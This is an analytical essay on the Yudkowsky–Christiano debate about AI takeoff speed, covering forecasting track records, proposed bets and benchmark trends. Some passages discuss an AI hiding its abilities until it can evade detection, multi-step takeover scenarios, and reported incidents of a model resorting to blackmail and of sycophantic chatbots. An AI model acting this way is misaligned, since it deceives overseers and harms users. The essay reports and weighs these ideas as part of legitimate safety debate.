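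Bensinger's idea of a track record was much broader. He would count the chemist Linus Pauling's discoveries, and also Pauling's bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C, although Pauling attached no probabilities to either. He guessed that a hundred forecasts of AI benchmarks from each leading figure would supply perhaps 1–10% of the evidence about whose reasoning on AGI to trust. But he and Yudkowsky believe that nobody can predict the details of AI progress well, so he said that if somebody did so in advance for years, it would "genuinely update us a bunch". Christiano had offered to do something close to this in 2021.

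In a private chat that another commenter quoted, Elizabeth van Nostrand suggested some common ground. She wrote that people can have valuable models without being good at narrow forecasts, but that narrow forecasts are much harder to fake, and that people who make vague predictions should not get credit for whatever happens.

### Garfinkel's list of misses

On 19 June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel took AI risk seriously, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-middle single digits of a percent. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's near-certainty no more weight than the opinion of any other smart person who had thought about the subject for a long time. Jotto999 had said that Yudkowsky had no track record, but Garfinkel treated Yudkowsky's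 public claims about technology in essays and debates as one, and judged it "at best fairly mixed".

Two of his six examples are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would probably destroy humanity. In 2001, he expected his small institute, which later became MIRI, to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

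Garfinkel's third example is the 2008 debate, in which Yudkowsky pictured a team in a basement whose AI rewrites its own code and soon takes over. Hanson had suggested this meant growth by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this "doesn't sound right" except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology. He thought it might take years to reach a critical point, with two to six orders of magnitude between that point and nanotechnology. Garfinkel considered even ten orders of magnitude far too extreme a claim to base on the reasons Yudkowsky gave.

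The remaining examples depend more on the reader's own views. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's arguments in the early 2010s had too many gaps to support the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers assigning. He also thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on coherence arguments, such as the one about the man who pays to swap drinks, since Shah and others had shown that these arguments imply little about how AI will behave. Finally, Garfinkel had not seen Yudkowsky publicly take the failures into account. Bensinger disputed this elsewhere and quoted Yudkowsky's admission that he would not have predicted AlphaGo and "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains".

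Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples because they were bad, and that a full survey would look better for Yudkowsky. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes a hundred predictions at 90% confidence gets about ten wrong, so six misses mean little unless the reader knows how many predictions there were. The same applies to a list of Yudkowsky's successes. But Garfinkel was also complaining about the confidence of the failed predictions, and a forecaster who is nearly certain should hardly ever be wrong. Garfinkel later explained that he had been reading old papers and mailing lists for another purpose and had come away thinking that Yudkowsky's record was worse than he had realised. He also said that in a second version he would either drop his claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

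Ngo objected strongly to the post, although he had spent much of September 2021 asking Yudkowsky for successful predictions. He wrote that new ideas in an unexplored field are very different from weather forecasts, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Researchers who have never said anything bold have no embarrassing failures to list. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but wanted people to correct for this and then give Yudkowsky's general picture considerable weight. This is compatible with his earlier demand. He had been testing one theory, and was now defending Yudkowsky as a source of ideas worth examining. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, but replied that this does not make his probabilities unusually reliable.

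Ngo and Shah then argued over how much the probabilities matter. Shah gave the example of a donor who wants to prevent human extinction and is considering work on pandemics. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, preventing a fatal pandemic saves humanity in only one world in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, it does so in more than half of worlds. The donor's decision depends heavily on whose estimate he believes. Ngo objected to taking single numbers from Yudkowsky's view without the rest of that view, since Yudkowsky also thinks money spent on AI safety achieves very little.

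Bensinger was annoyed that Jotto999 had shared Garfinkel's post on Twitter. He complained that Jotto999 had said successes without probabilities could not count towards a good track record, but was now pleased to see failures without probabilities count towards a bad one. Jotto999 replied that Garfinkel's list was not a forecasting record either, but that critics may fairly point to the mistakes of someone who claims to have anticipated events well while keeping his forecasts unscorable. Jotto999 added that otherwise nobody could criticise a pundit at all.

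The reply is reasonable up to a point, because one clear counterexample can refute a claim to be nearly always right. But to show that Yudkowsky forecasts worse than other people, Jotto999 would have needed the same kind of evidence he demanded from Yudkowsky.

### Christiano's criticisms in June 2022

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano replied with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, in which he stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them. He agreed with Yudkowsky more than readers of the 2021 transcripts might have expected. He thought an AI catastrophe might well look like an abrupt coup, with no clear alarm beforehand. He expected AI to take years, not decades, to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition, with a real chance of it taking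 only months.

Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreed about what would come before an AI coup. Yudkowsky often described an AI that uses nanotechnology to overpower humanity. Christiano thought that by the time any AI could do this, other AIs would already have killed people in more boring ways or greatly accelerated human research. He could not tell whether there was "a more realistic picture of AI development under the surface" of Yudkowsky's stories.

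He suspected that Yudkowsky imagined AI systems lying in wait and hiding their abilities. Yudkowsky had given a reason for this sudden change in behaviour in his commentary in Yudkowsky and Christiano. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has good reason to do nothing suspicious until it is certain it can hide everything. Its abilities might improve smoothly in the meantime, but people would see nothing until the catastrophe. He thought the developers might also keep quiet. If their AI could design nanotechnology that was not yet good enough to save the world, they would wait, because a demonstration would attract unwelcome attention.

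Christiano answered that developers constantly train AI to do things that look impressive, and that training adjusts the system towards whatever scores well. An AI that deliberately held back would score worse, so training would tend to remove that behavior. He concluded that before an AI can develop nanotechnology, "we will definitely have had systems" that did something slightly less impressive. He expected the same in AI research, and thought the earlier systems would also help with alignment.

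From this, an observer knows to look for a series of technical achievements by AI that leads up towards nanotechnology. Christiano would be badly wrong if the first such achievement were nanotechnology itself. Yudkowsky would not be as wrong if the series appeared, because he had told Ngo that he was fairly comfortable with AI proving famous theorems before the end, and because he could always describe the last step as the one that mattered.

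Christiano also claimed that if Yudkowsky had made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, he would have been "losing a lot of them to people more like me". He said Yudkowsky had got two relevant predictions wrong, by betting that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they found in 2012, and by expecting real AI to come from a small group, not a large industry. Christiano took these errors as evidence that Yudkowsky does not understand how scientific fields work, and argued that he should therefore be less sure that alignment researchers will fail.

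The third claim was about language models. Yudkowsky was fairly confident that nobody could train a powerful AI by having it imitate human thought, because too much of that thought happens below the surface. Christiano believed that five years of progress had raised the chance that such training would be competitive to about 50%. He suspected that Yudkowsky should have lost credit for this but couldn't be sure, and wished Yudkowsky "would say something about his future predictions".

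The small-group prediction is the most relevant of these, since Yudkowsky made it in public and it concerns AI. The first claim is much weaker evidence, because nobody can score predictions that Yudkowsky never made. Christiano had himself objected in 2021 to people who say afterwards that reality proved them right. The Olympiad forecast, which was later resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, was still open.

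### What the sharp left turn predicts

In *A central AI alignment problem* (15 June 2022), Soares called the abrupt change he expected the "sharp left turn". He argued that at some point an AI would start to generalise so well beyond its training that it mastered fields such as physics and bioengineering and could threaten the whole world, and that its alignment training would then fail to carry over. He reasoned that many kinds of training push an AI towards the same effective ways of thinking, while nothing comparable pulls its goals towards those its developers wanted. He compared this to evolution, which shaped people to spread their genes, although people later invented condoms.

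Soares reported that people often answered him with a version of Christiano's argument, in which a government or other large body first gets a slightly worse AI and uses it to stop any single AI from taking over. He replied that evolution had been continuous too, yet humans with machines suddenly far exceeded other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight. He knew the usual replies, such as that human culture caused the jump, but chose not to argue further.

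Soares did describe AI before the "sharp left turn", using an imaginary company called OpenMind. It trains its systems to follow goals in plain English, to let operators remove them from games, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff decide that alignment is easy. Soares expected real systems to improve on tests like these, but he did not find this reassuring about what would happen after the turn.

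In a footnote he raised the objection that this makes the theory unfalsifiable. He answered that he was not planning to ignore evidence, but was naming in advance some results that he would not count against himself, partly so that he could refer back to the post when people later asked him to change his mind. He admitted that his model had the "inconvenient property" that sceptics would probably stay sceptical until too late, because everybody had already seen most of the early evidence he expected. He thought two things might change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined the model, or AI passing certain thresholds of ability with no sharp turn. He could describe those thresholds only as "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it".

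Soares deserves some credit for saying this beforehand. It keeps him from later claiming surprise at good results on moral questions, and protects him from the charge of changing his criteria. But the optimists also expect good results on these tests, so such results would barely favor either view. The thresholds could have separated the two views. Suppose Soares had written that he would halve his confidence if an AI could design and carry out new biology experiments for a year while its alignment training still held. A critic could then have said how likely that was and waited to see whether it happened.

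A commenter approached the same gap by asking about the order in which abilities appear. Scientific reasoning and the coherent pursuit of goals may share some deep structure, as Yudkowsky believes, but an AI might still become superhuman at the first long before the second. In the commenter's analogy, somebody before the industrial revolution might have argued that because matter and energy are fundamentally the same, people who learn to harness enormous energy will soon create enormous amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making one kilogram of matter would take about 25 terawatt-hours, roughly a month of Britain's electricity. The commenter asked why Soares thought the constants for intelligence were different. With an answer, Soares could have made predictions about AI before the turn, such as how good it could become at science while it still had no goals of its own.

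Other researchers doubted that the sharp left turn would come without warning. A September 2022 post listed on LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* page is titled *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*. People have also disagreed about how much the years without a turn count as evidence against one. In a comment on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the argument, one reader was optimistic because developers gain experience with each generation of models and can fix what is missing before the next. Someone replied with what they called an uncharitable paraphrase, that there would never be a turn because there had not been one yet.

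Years without the turn are evidence against the theory only if the theory gave the turn some chance of happening in them. If Soares had put that chance at 10% a year, the probability of three years without the turn would be 0.9³, or 73%. Those three years would then favor the view that it will never happen by a ratio of about 1.4, which is less than half a bit of evidence. Soares gave no yearly probability, so observers cannot tell how much evidence there has been.

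### Turner's attempt to bet with Soares

In 2023 Alex Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong), an alignment researcher who helped develop shard theory, complained that people rarely bet on existential risk from AI. He wrote, without repeating the proposed terms, that his recent attempt to operationalise a bet with Soares "went nowhere". He added that Christiano's attempt to bet with Yudkowsky had gone "nowhere, or barely anywhere", because the Olympiad forecast seemed to him weak and unrelated to the real disagreement. He took Christiano a lot more seriously for being so ready to bet.

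A defender of Yudkowsky replied that this was not an honest summary. In the defender's view, Yudkowsky had claimed to know where AI was heading but not how it would get there, just as someone could use physics to predict that people will send a probe to the Moon without knowing what rockets will look like in five years. Christiano had claimed to know the path, because he expected smooth progress. Yudkowsky had therefore suggested that Christiano list many concrete predictions, and was willing to bet against the list as a whole without a rival forecast for each item. The defender also pointed out that Yudkowsky had spent many hours looking for terms for a bet.

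Turner was not persuaded. He thought Yudkowsky had invited Christiano to "unilaterally stick his neck out" and would then judge the results by a standard that existed only in Yudkowsky's head. He said he would think better of the offer if someone could show him a formal version, with conditions for settling it and a score for both men. He gave no credit for the hours spent trying to agree on a bet, because people who want to avoid a bet can also appear to try. He said his own beliefs about AI could be refuted, and that one experimental result had immediately destroyed his belief in shard theory, until he noticed he had the data backwards.

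The defender was right that Yudkowsky had suggested betting against a collection of predictions, and such a bet can work. Yudkowsky would have needed only to say how many of the predictions he expected to fail, without having an opinion on each one, but he never gave a number. The defender also said that "actual bets were in fact made", and Turner asked for their probabilities and conditions. Christiano and Yudkowsky had agreed on these only for the bet about Olympiad gold.

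### A bet with written terms

In April 2022 Matthew Barnett, who had posted the graph of language-model scores in the 2021 comments, showed that people could quickly settle terms for bets on AI progress. He and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI forecaster, offered to bet up to $1,000 against people who thought AGI might be only a few years away. They listed events they would expect to see if those people were right, including an AI scoring over 80% on every subject in MMLU (a large multiple-choice exam), an AI scoring over 90% on the MATH competition problems, and a gold medal at the IMO.

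They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of the events would happen before 2026, or at three to one in their own favour that no more than one would happen before 2030. Someone taking the other side would expect to profit if he put the chance of two or more events happening before the deadline above 50% for the 2026 bet, or above 75% for the 2030 bet.

Two LessWrong users accepted, Tomás B. for 2026 and Nathan Helm-Burger for 2030. In November 2022 Barnett wrote that he would probably lose. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both concessions came years before the first deadline.

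Barnett and Besiroglu succeeded in arranging a bet partly because their question was easier to bet on. Their opponents expected particular abilities to arrive soon, so both sides could name events that would settle the bet, and the winner could collect before AI had transformed the world. The result was evidence that AI was advancing faster than Barnett and Besiroglu had thought. It did little to show whether Christiano or Yudkowsky was right, since early high scores on MMLU and MATH could come from either fast, smooth progress or a sudden jump.

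## How each side reads the record

Barnett and Besiroglu lost their bet because AI improved faster than they had expected, yet by 2025 they were among the harshest critics of Yudkowsky's theory. These facts are compatible, because a forecaster can be badly wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right about whether it improves in jumps. People on both sides have since cited the record of AI progress as support, but several of their claims treat these separate questions as one.

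### Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligent AI made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. A page in the book's online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, begins with the answer "Probably."

The page concedes that progress looks smooth by some measures, such as the length of task that AI can complete, which has grown roughly exponentially. It then argues that smooth changes can have sudden results, using two examples that Yudkowsky also used in 2021, the nuclear pile and the human brain.

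The account of the brain has changed, though. In 2021 Yudkowsky objected when Christiano guessed that human brains differ from chimpanzees' mainly in size. According to the supplement, the main difference in gross anatomy is that human brains are three or four times larger, so an AI three or four times larger than today's might be enough to cross the threshold, or researchers might need a new architecture and a decade of work.

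Yudkowsky had also said in 2021 that his view would gain support if GPT-style systems stalled until somebody found a new architecture. This had not happened by the time of the book, when chatbots still relied on the transformer, invented in 2017. The supplement is now compatible with either result.

It also lists other candidates for the missing piece. Developers might fix AI's poor long-term memory, or its inability to keep learning after training, and something might then "click". AI might also start to build better AI. The page gives no probabilities or dates for any of these and openly says that nobody knows where the thresholds are, so a reader in 2025 could not have used it to predict which improvement would produce a jump.

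In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares come close to claiming that the record already supports them. They write that AlphaGo shocked people, whatever graphs researchers drew afterwards, and that the transformer was only modestly better than rival designs on such graphs, yet AI became far more useful. But they set this reading aside because their argument no longer depends much on the speed of takeoff. On the same page they say that the speed does not affect the outcome, and that the possibility of a fast takeoff only makes it more urgent to act.

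Bensinger developed this point in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The philosopher William MacAskill had criticised the book for skipping the period in which AI gradually goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bensinger answered that the book's disaster story is a gradual takeoff, in which AI progress stalls at around the human level. Its fictional AI, Sable, makes a leap during a 16-hour run, which Bensinger says was modelled on what OpenAI's o3 model had just done on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI. He thought everybody agreed that the field often takes steps of this size, and that they add up to fairly smooth curves "from a certain point of view".

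Bensinger compared a gradual takeoff to giving a general one new soldier a day. There is still a first day on which the general could stage a coup, and his good behaviour before then does not prove much about his behaviour afterwards. If Bensinger is right, smooth progress would not be evidence against the book's main claim, nor would a sudden jump be evidence for it. Both would still be evidence about takeoff speed, on which he and the supplement still hold a view.

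Bensinger also cited the Olympiad forecast, writing that Christiano had given hard takeoff 30%, had said he might move to 50% if he lost, "and then he did lose that bet". He left out that Christiano had said he would update less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, which is what happened. But Bensinger added that he did not know Christiano's current probabilities, and he used the episode only to argue that nobody should stake everyone's life on a gradual takeoff, an argument for which even a 30% chance of hard takeoff would be enough.

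### Critics of the book

Barnett had complained on LessWrong that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe they expect. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the complaint more general. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human labour, and they open by acknowledging that their critics expect this work to destroy the world.

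Barnett and colleagues conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory "only ever explains data after the fact". They write that the two did not foresee language models or predict that AI as capable as today's would be easy to make friendly, but said when such AI arrived that their theory had been compatible with it all along.

The first part of this is fair, since nobody has pointed to a forecast of language models that either man made. The part about friendly behaviour is less fair to Soares. In his post on the sharp left turn, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he said that he, like the optimists, expected AI to improve on tests of good behaviour.

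Yudkowsky and Soares claim some observations as successes. Their supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users absurdly, and chatbots that drew people into delusions. They say this is just what one would expect if training gives AI alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and flattery are very human, so the list supports the opposite theory. Both sides are explaining the behaviour after the fact, since neither had said beforehand how often it expected such behaviour or what would make it alien rather than human.

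The essay argues that takeoff will be gradual because most technologies develop in increments, and that there is a wide range of intermediate cases between a powerless AI and one that could conquer the world. Microsoft is somewhere in that range because it would be hard to shut down but could not wipe out humanity. Developers could watch AI pass through the range and correct its faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. This describes what would follow from a gradual takeoff more than it shows that takeoff will be gradual. The GPT evidence comes from the low end of the range, where Bensinger's general also behaved well.

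Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for *Asterisk*, also thought that the speed of progress mattered more than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes her claim that most people working on the problem expect AI to keep enough "fundamental continuity with existing systems" for work done now to be useful. She attributed the disagreement to empirical beliefs about how capabilities progress. In his reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms of MIRI agreed that a long, slow period with weaker AI would be valuable, but argued that nobody gains real experience of an AI strong enough to take over the world until one exists.

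Some of Yudkowsky's defenders directed the charge of unfalsifiability back at his opponents. One argued that a view is testable or untestable only relative to another view. The prediction that a house fire will spread can be tested against the view that it will go out, but not against the view that it will spread but spare the dog. By this reasoning, if Yudkowsky's theory can't be tested against the gradual view, the gradual view can't be tested against his either. A critic objected that the two sides need not be equally at fault, because a theory that allows the sky to be any colour is flawed regardless of what its rivals predict.

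MIRI's staff had become more pessimistic over the years. Turner argued that if this was because of what they saw, there must have been something else they could have seen that would have made them less pessimistic. Suppose someone gives a theory 60% and will raise this to 80% if a certain test fails. If they think the test is equally likely to pass or fail, they have to go down to 40% if it passes, because 60% must be the average of the two. So anyone who counts the last few years as evidence for fast takeoff ought to be able to describe what would have been evidence against it.

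### Observers who split the verdict

Alexander ended his 2022 summary by giving the result under the heading "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally". Forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four points lower than before the debate. Most still agreed with Christiano, but a few had moved towards Yudkowsky. None of the debate's forecasts had come due yet, so the verdict was based on whom readers believed.

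*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) is a more serious attempt to score predictions, though it covers the earlier debate of 2008–2013. It reviews about 700 pages for claims that events had since tested, and concludes that Hanson did slightly better than Yudkowsky. One large reason is that Yudkowsky had expected clever algorithms to matter far more than hardware, but the decade's advances needed enormous amounts of hardware. The paper acknowledges that a reader who weighted the topics differently could call the result a draw or a clear win for Hanson.

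Commenters disagreed about individual items. Hanson had expected AI systems to share knowledge easily, and the writer credited him because researchers can transfer parts of one network to another. Two commenters would have credited Yudkowsky instead, since laboratories mostly train each new model from scratch. Another thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the questions because the intelligence explosion had not happened yet. A later reader remarked that a prediction may have been no better than astrology if people still argue about whether it came true after its date has passed.

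Larsen, in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, rejects the terms of the dispute. He thinks "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts that people have defined in several incompatible ways, including Christiano's test of world output. This fairly describes what has happened since 2023. Some people use "fast" to mean that AI will arrive soon, others use it to mean that AI will improve in jumps, and the growth bet was about neither. After the Olympiad question resolved, a reader commenting on Christiano's post said he had forgotten why people lumped slow timelines together with smooth takeoff, then recalled that Christiano had seemed to believe in both.

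### Four measurements

Both sides can now cite far more data than in 2021. The four measures below did not exist then, so neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had given a probability for any of these results. In some cases, though, one of them had stated a general view on which the result was more likely.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warns that METR's tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer.

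This length, the time horizon, has grown faster in recent years. According to the January table, it had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 in a year, and the second by 17. The UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) gives a later, less extreme estimate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with a doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

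If GPT-4's 3.5 minutes had doubled every 196 days, the figure would have been just under three hours in March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. At that rate, models would have needed about 16 more months to reach 16 hours. By AI Impacts' method, AI was therefore a little over one year ahead of trend, compared with about ten years for AlphaGo Zero. The true lead may be larger, because 16 hours is a minimum. A curve of this kind was more likely on Christiano's view. He expected useful abilities to rise smoothly, with the doublings getting shorter, though he had not forecast the rate. Yudkowsky would only say that a trend might continue or might break.

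Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. The best score rose from 125.8 with GPT-4 to 150 with GPT-5 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated) and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). Epoch found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The pace has hardly changed since then, and the graph is close to two straight lines with a bend between them.

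Neither man's view did better in this case, since both men would have drawn one straight line. The bend matches Bensinger's claim, in his reply to MacAskill, that a trend usually holds for a few years until something changes and a new trend takes over, but he wrote that more than a year after the bend.

The most dramatic result is on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, reported a best score of 0.5% by a leading AI model. In July its *Claude Opus 5* gave 30.2% for the Anthropic model of that name. In September its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave 62.7% on the version of the test it uses to compare models. (Astra got 99.9% with software that included memory features designed by OpenAI.)

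In 2021 Christiano said he expected AI to move slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks. Scores on this test rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in under six months, which was less likely on his view than on the view that progress comes in jumps. But the rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test's designers chose puzzles that people could solve and AI at the time could not, so the first scores had to be close to zero.

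Recent models have performed above the earlier trend on the UK AI Security Institute's own cyber-security tasks. Nobody in the 2021 debate had plotted that trend. Christiano and Yudkowsky would presumably both have extended whatever trend line existed, and their forecasts would have been too low.

### How one curve can suit both views

In his summary, Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper reporting that it has improved on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms all of society. A gradualist can point to the growth rate, which is the same in both years, while Yudkowsky can point to how much society changed in the later one.

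Whether the record shows a jump depends on the scale used. Christiano's test for jumpiness is a year with four times more change than any earlier one. METR's January table gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from that November. The record therefore rose by 260 minutes within 2025, compared with 60 minutes in all the years up to that February, so 2025 counts as a jump. Measured in doublings instead of minutes, the pace went from about two a year to about four, so there was no jump.

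Conversely, a change of unit can make progress on ARC-AGI-3 look steadier. The ratio of points a model won to points it missed was about 1 to 199 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July, and 1.7 to 1 in September. It roughly tripled every month in both periods, which makes a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Yudkowsky could fairly object, as he did to Christiano's "stones" in Go, that someone has searched for a unit that makes the past look predictable. The line also rests on only three data points, from different models.

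A steepening curve is also hard to interpret, because both sides expected one. Suppose one forecaster thinks the next doubling will take four months and each later one will take 10% less time than the last. Another thinks doublings will keep taking four months until AI can do research without people, and will then take a day. The first expects three doublings in 10.8 months and the second expects them in 12, although they predict completely different takeoffs. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its method that had inflated some recent horizons, which changed them by up to 20%. At this pace, a 20% change equals about 1.3 months of progress, which is more than the difference between the two forecasts.

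Modern gradualists also expect rapid progress. In a reply under Bensinger's post, MacAskill wrote that he expects massive acceleration. His best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, three to five years of progress will happen in one year, which is slow by Yudkowsky's standards. He gives a 10–20% chance of a much larger explosion. If the time horizon now doubles every four months, three years of progress in one year would raise it from 16 hours to about 8,000 hours, or four years of a person's full-time work.

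Steady growth in an underlying quantity such as intelligence can also produce sudden changes in the abilities people care about, such as whether AI can outwit humanity. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* makes this argument against MacAskill. If a takeover needs 20 steps and fails when any of them goes wrong, an AI that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 12%, and at 99% in 82%.

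Schaeffer's group could make sudden jumps in measured ability disappear by giving models partial credit, but that method doesn't carry over to an AI takeover, where only full success counts. Yudkowsky had granted in 2021 that smooth trends might underlie the events that ended the world. He said people could have used those trends to predict the sudden events if they had first "watched it all happen on a few other planets".

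### Have smooth trends refuted fast takeoff?

The usual reply to this claim is that nobody expected the jump yet. One LessWrong commenter who leans towards the fast view wrote that people had always expected it once AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself. The commenter also called the smoothness so far "mildly surprising", which few others on that side have conceded.

The reply is partly right. If the jump comes only when AI can take over AI research, the years before then provide almost no evidence about it. But in 2021 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo and EfficientZero as evidence against Christiano's view. If he counts jumps on ordinary benchmarks as evidence, he also has to count benchmarks without jumps against his own view.

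Under the probabilities in Christiano's EfficientZero example, nine quiet benchmarks and one like ARC-AGI-3 would favor Christiano by about two to one, or one bit. That overstates the evidence, because the same few models are tested on all ten benchmarks, so the results tend to move together, and because nobody picked the ten in advance.

Alexander offered a more general argument for the gradual view. Someone who has crossed a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau, with perhaps three cliffs along the way, should not expect the largest cliff yet to be just out of sight without specific evidence for it. This is a good reason to start out favouring Christiano, and each further period of gradual progress adds a little support. The argument is weaker if future progress is different in kind, as it would be if AI began to do the research by itself. Alexander did not expect such a sharp change,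 because tools like Codex were already helping researchers a little in 2022, and he thought the human share of the work would shrink gradually.

Smooth benchmarks also don't test Christiano's main prediction, which is about the doublings of world output. The commenter who found the smoothness surprising was still willing to bet at two to one, given good terms, that this prediction would be false, because AI's abilities were growing much faster than the economic value it produced. A smooth rise in ability with little effect on world growth fits Christiano's forecast if the growth comes later, but it is also what Yudkowsky said the last years would look like.

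### Has repeated surprise confirmed it?

AI has repeatedly done things earlier than forecasters expected, and people who expect a fast takeoff sometimes cite this as evidence for it. Most of these surprises were about timing. Suppose that in April 2024 a forecaster expected Epoch's index to keep rising at its old pace of about eight points a year. It rose by 15 a year instead, so his forecast would have been seven points too low after one year and 14 too low after two. He would have been surprised both times, even though the index was rising in a straight line.

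Christiano had planned to update separately on timing and abruptness if an AI won an Olympiad gold. Repeated surprises support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, but a person can hold that view without expecting AI to become overwhelmingly powerful within days.

A surprise also helps Yudkowsky only if he had given the event a higher probability than his opponents did. He clearly did so only for the Olympiad. Christiano's forecast for coding income failed, but Yudkowsky gave no numbers for it. Other people's failures, such as the bet that Barnett and Besiroglu lost, do not count towards his score.

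How predictable GPT-6 Astra seemed depended heavily on which benchmark an observer had been watching. Someone who added 15 points a year to GPT-5's score on Epoch's index would have predicted 166 for September 2026, and Astra scored 167. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra more than doubled a record set six weeks earlier.

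## Why so few bets could be made

ARC-AGI-3 did not exist in 2021, but Christiano and Yudkowsky could have picked a dozen benchmarks that did and each written down his predictions for them. They tried something like this in their conversations of 22–24 September 2021, which Cotra and Shulman joined. They discussed several possible bets but agreed on none. The table lists these alongside the other attempts.

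| Case | Request | Offer or answer | What blocked agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo and Yudkowsky, 2021 | Past successes of Yudkowsky's theory | Everyday examples and a claim about large trained AIs | They disagreed about what counts as a prediction | Nothing that anyone could score |
| World growth, 2021–2022 | A bet on fast growth before the end | Christiano offered a deadline and early payment | Yudkowsky could win only near the end | No bet |
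| Coding tools, 2021 | A forecast of income | Yudkowsky offered to bet on jumpy growth against smooth growth | They had no measure of jumpiness | No bet |
| Basket of benchmarks, 2021 | How many trends will break upwards in two or three years | Cotra offered to find someone to choose the benchmarks | Yudkowsky expected both men to extend the same data | No numbers |
| Riemann Hypothesis, 2021 | Whether a machine proof comes before fast growth | Christiano said one in three | Yudkowsky's numbers were for a different event | No bet |
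| Efficiency of new methods, 2021 | What would count against Christiano | Christiano named a tenfold saving in computing power | The figures were hard to obtain, and Yudkowsky gave no probability | No bet |
| Olympiad gold, 2021–2022 | A probability for 2025 | 8% and 16% | Nothing | One bit for Yudkowsky |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | A bet against very early AGI | A written list of events, with odds | Nothing | They conceded in 2023 |
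| Turner and Soares, 2023 | A bet related to AI risk | Turner did not repeat the terms | Unknown | No bet |

### Similar forecasts, different interests

Cotra's proposal was the simplest, a bet on a basket of performance measures. Yudkowsky would bet that more than an agreed number of them would rise above trend within two or three years, without having to say which ones.

Yudkowsky liked the principle but was pessimistic about the terms. He imagined pointing to a trend of his own, that AI takes less and less time to go from matching people to far surpassing them, and Christiano replying that he was happy to bet on that trend too. Yudkowsky thought that Christiano's theory, applied without looking at the data, would have predicted a constant interval. But both men would look at the data, as any good forecaster does. He suggested that betting would be easier if each of them saw only the values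 for 2010 and 2011 and had to predict the rest from his own theory. They would have needed benchmarks that neither man already knew.

He was also willing to give Christiano credit for beating other forecasters, without betting against him. Shulman linked to a Metaculus forecasting tournament on AI. Christiano was willing to bet against its forecasts but thought it would be more useful to argue about the main points of dispute.

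Neither man said how many trends he expected to break, so it is hard to know how similar their forecasts were. Even a clear result might have meant little to Yudkowsky, because he thought measurable trends were especially likely to continue, partly because researchers work to raise scores on known tests. He expected the surprises to come in what people could sense about an AI's intelligence, which is much harder to bet on.

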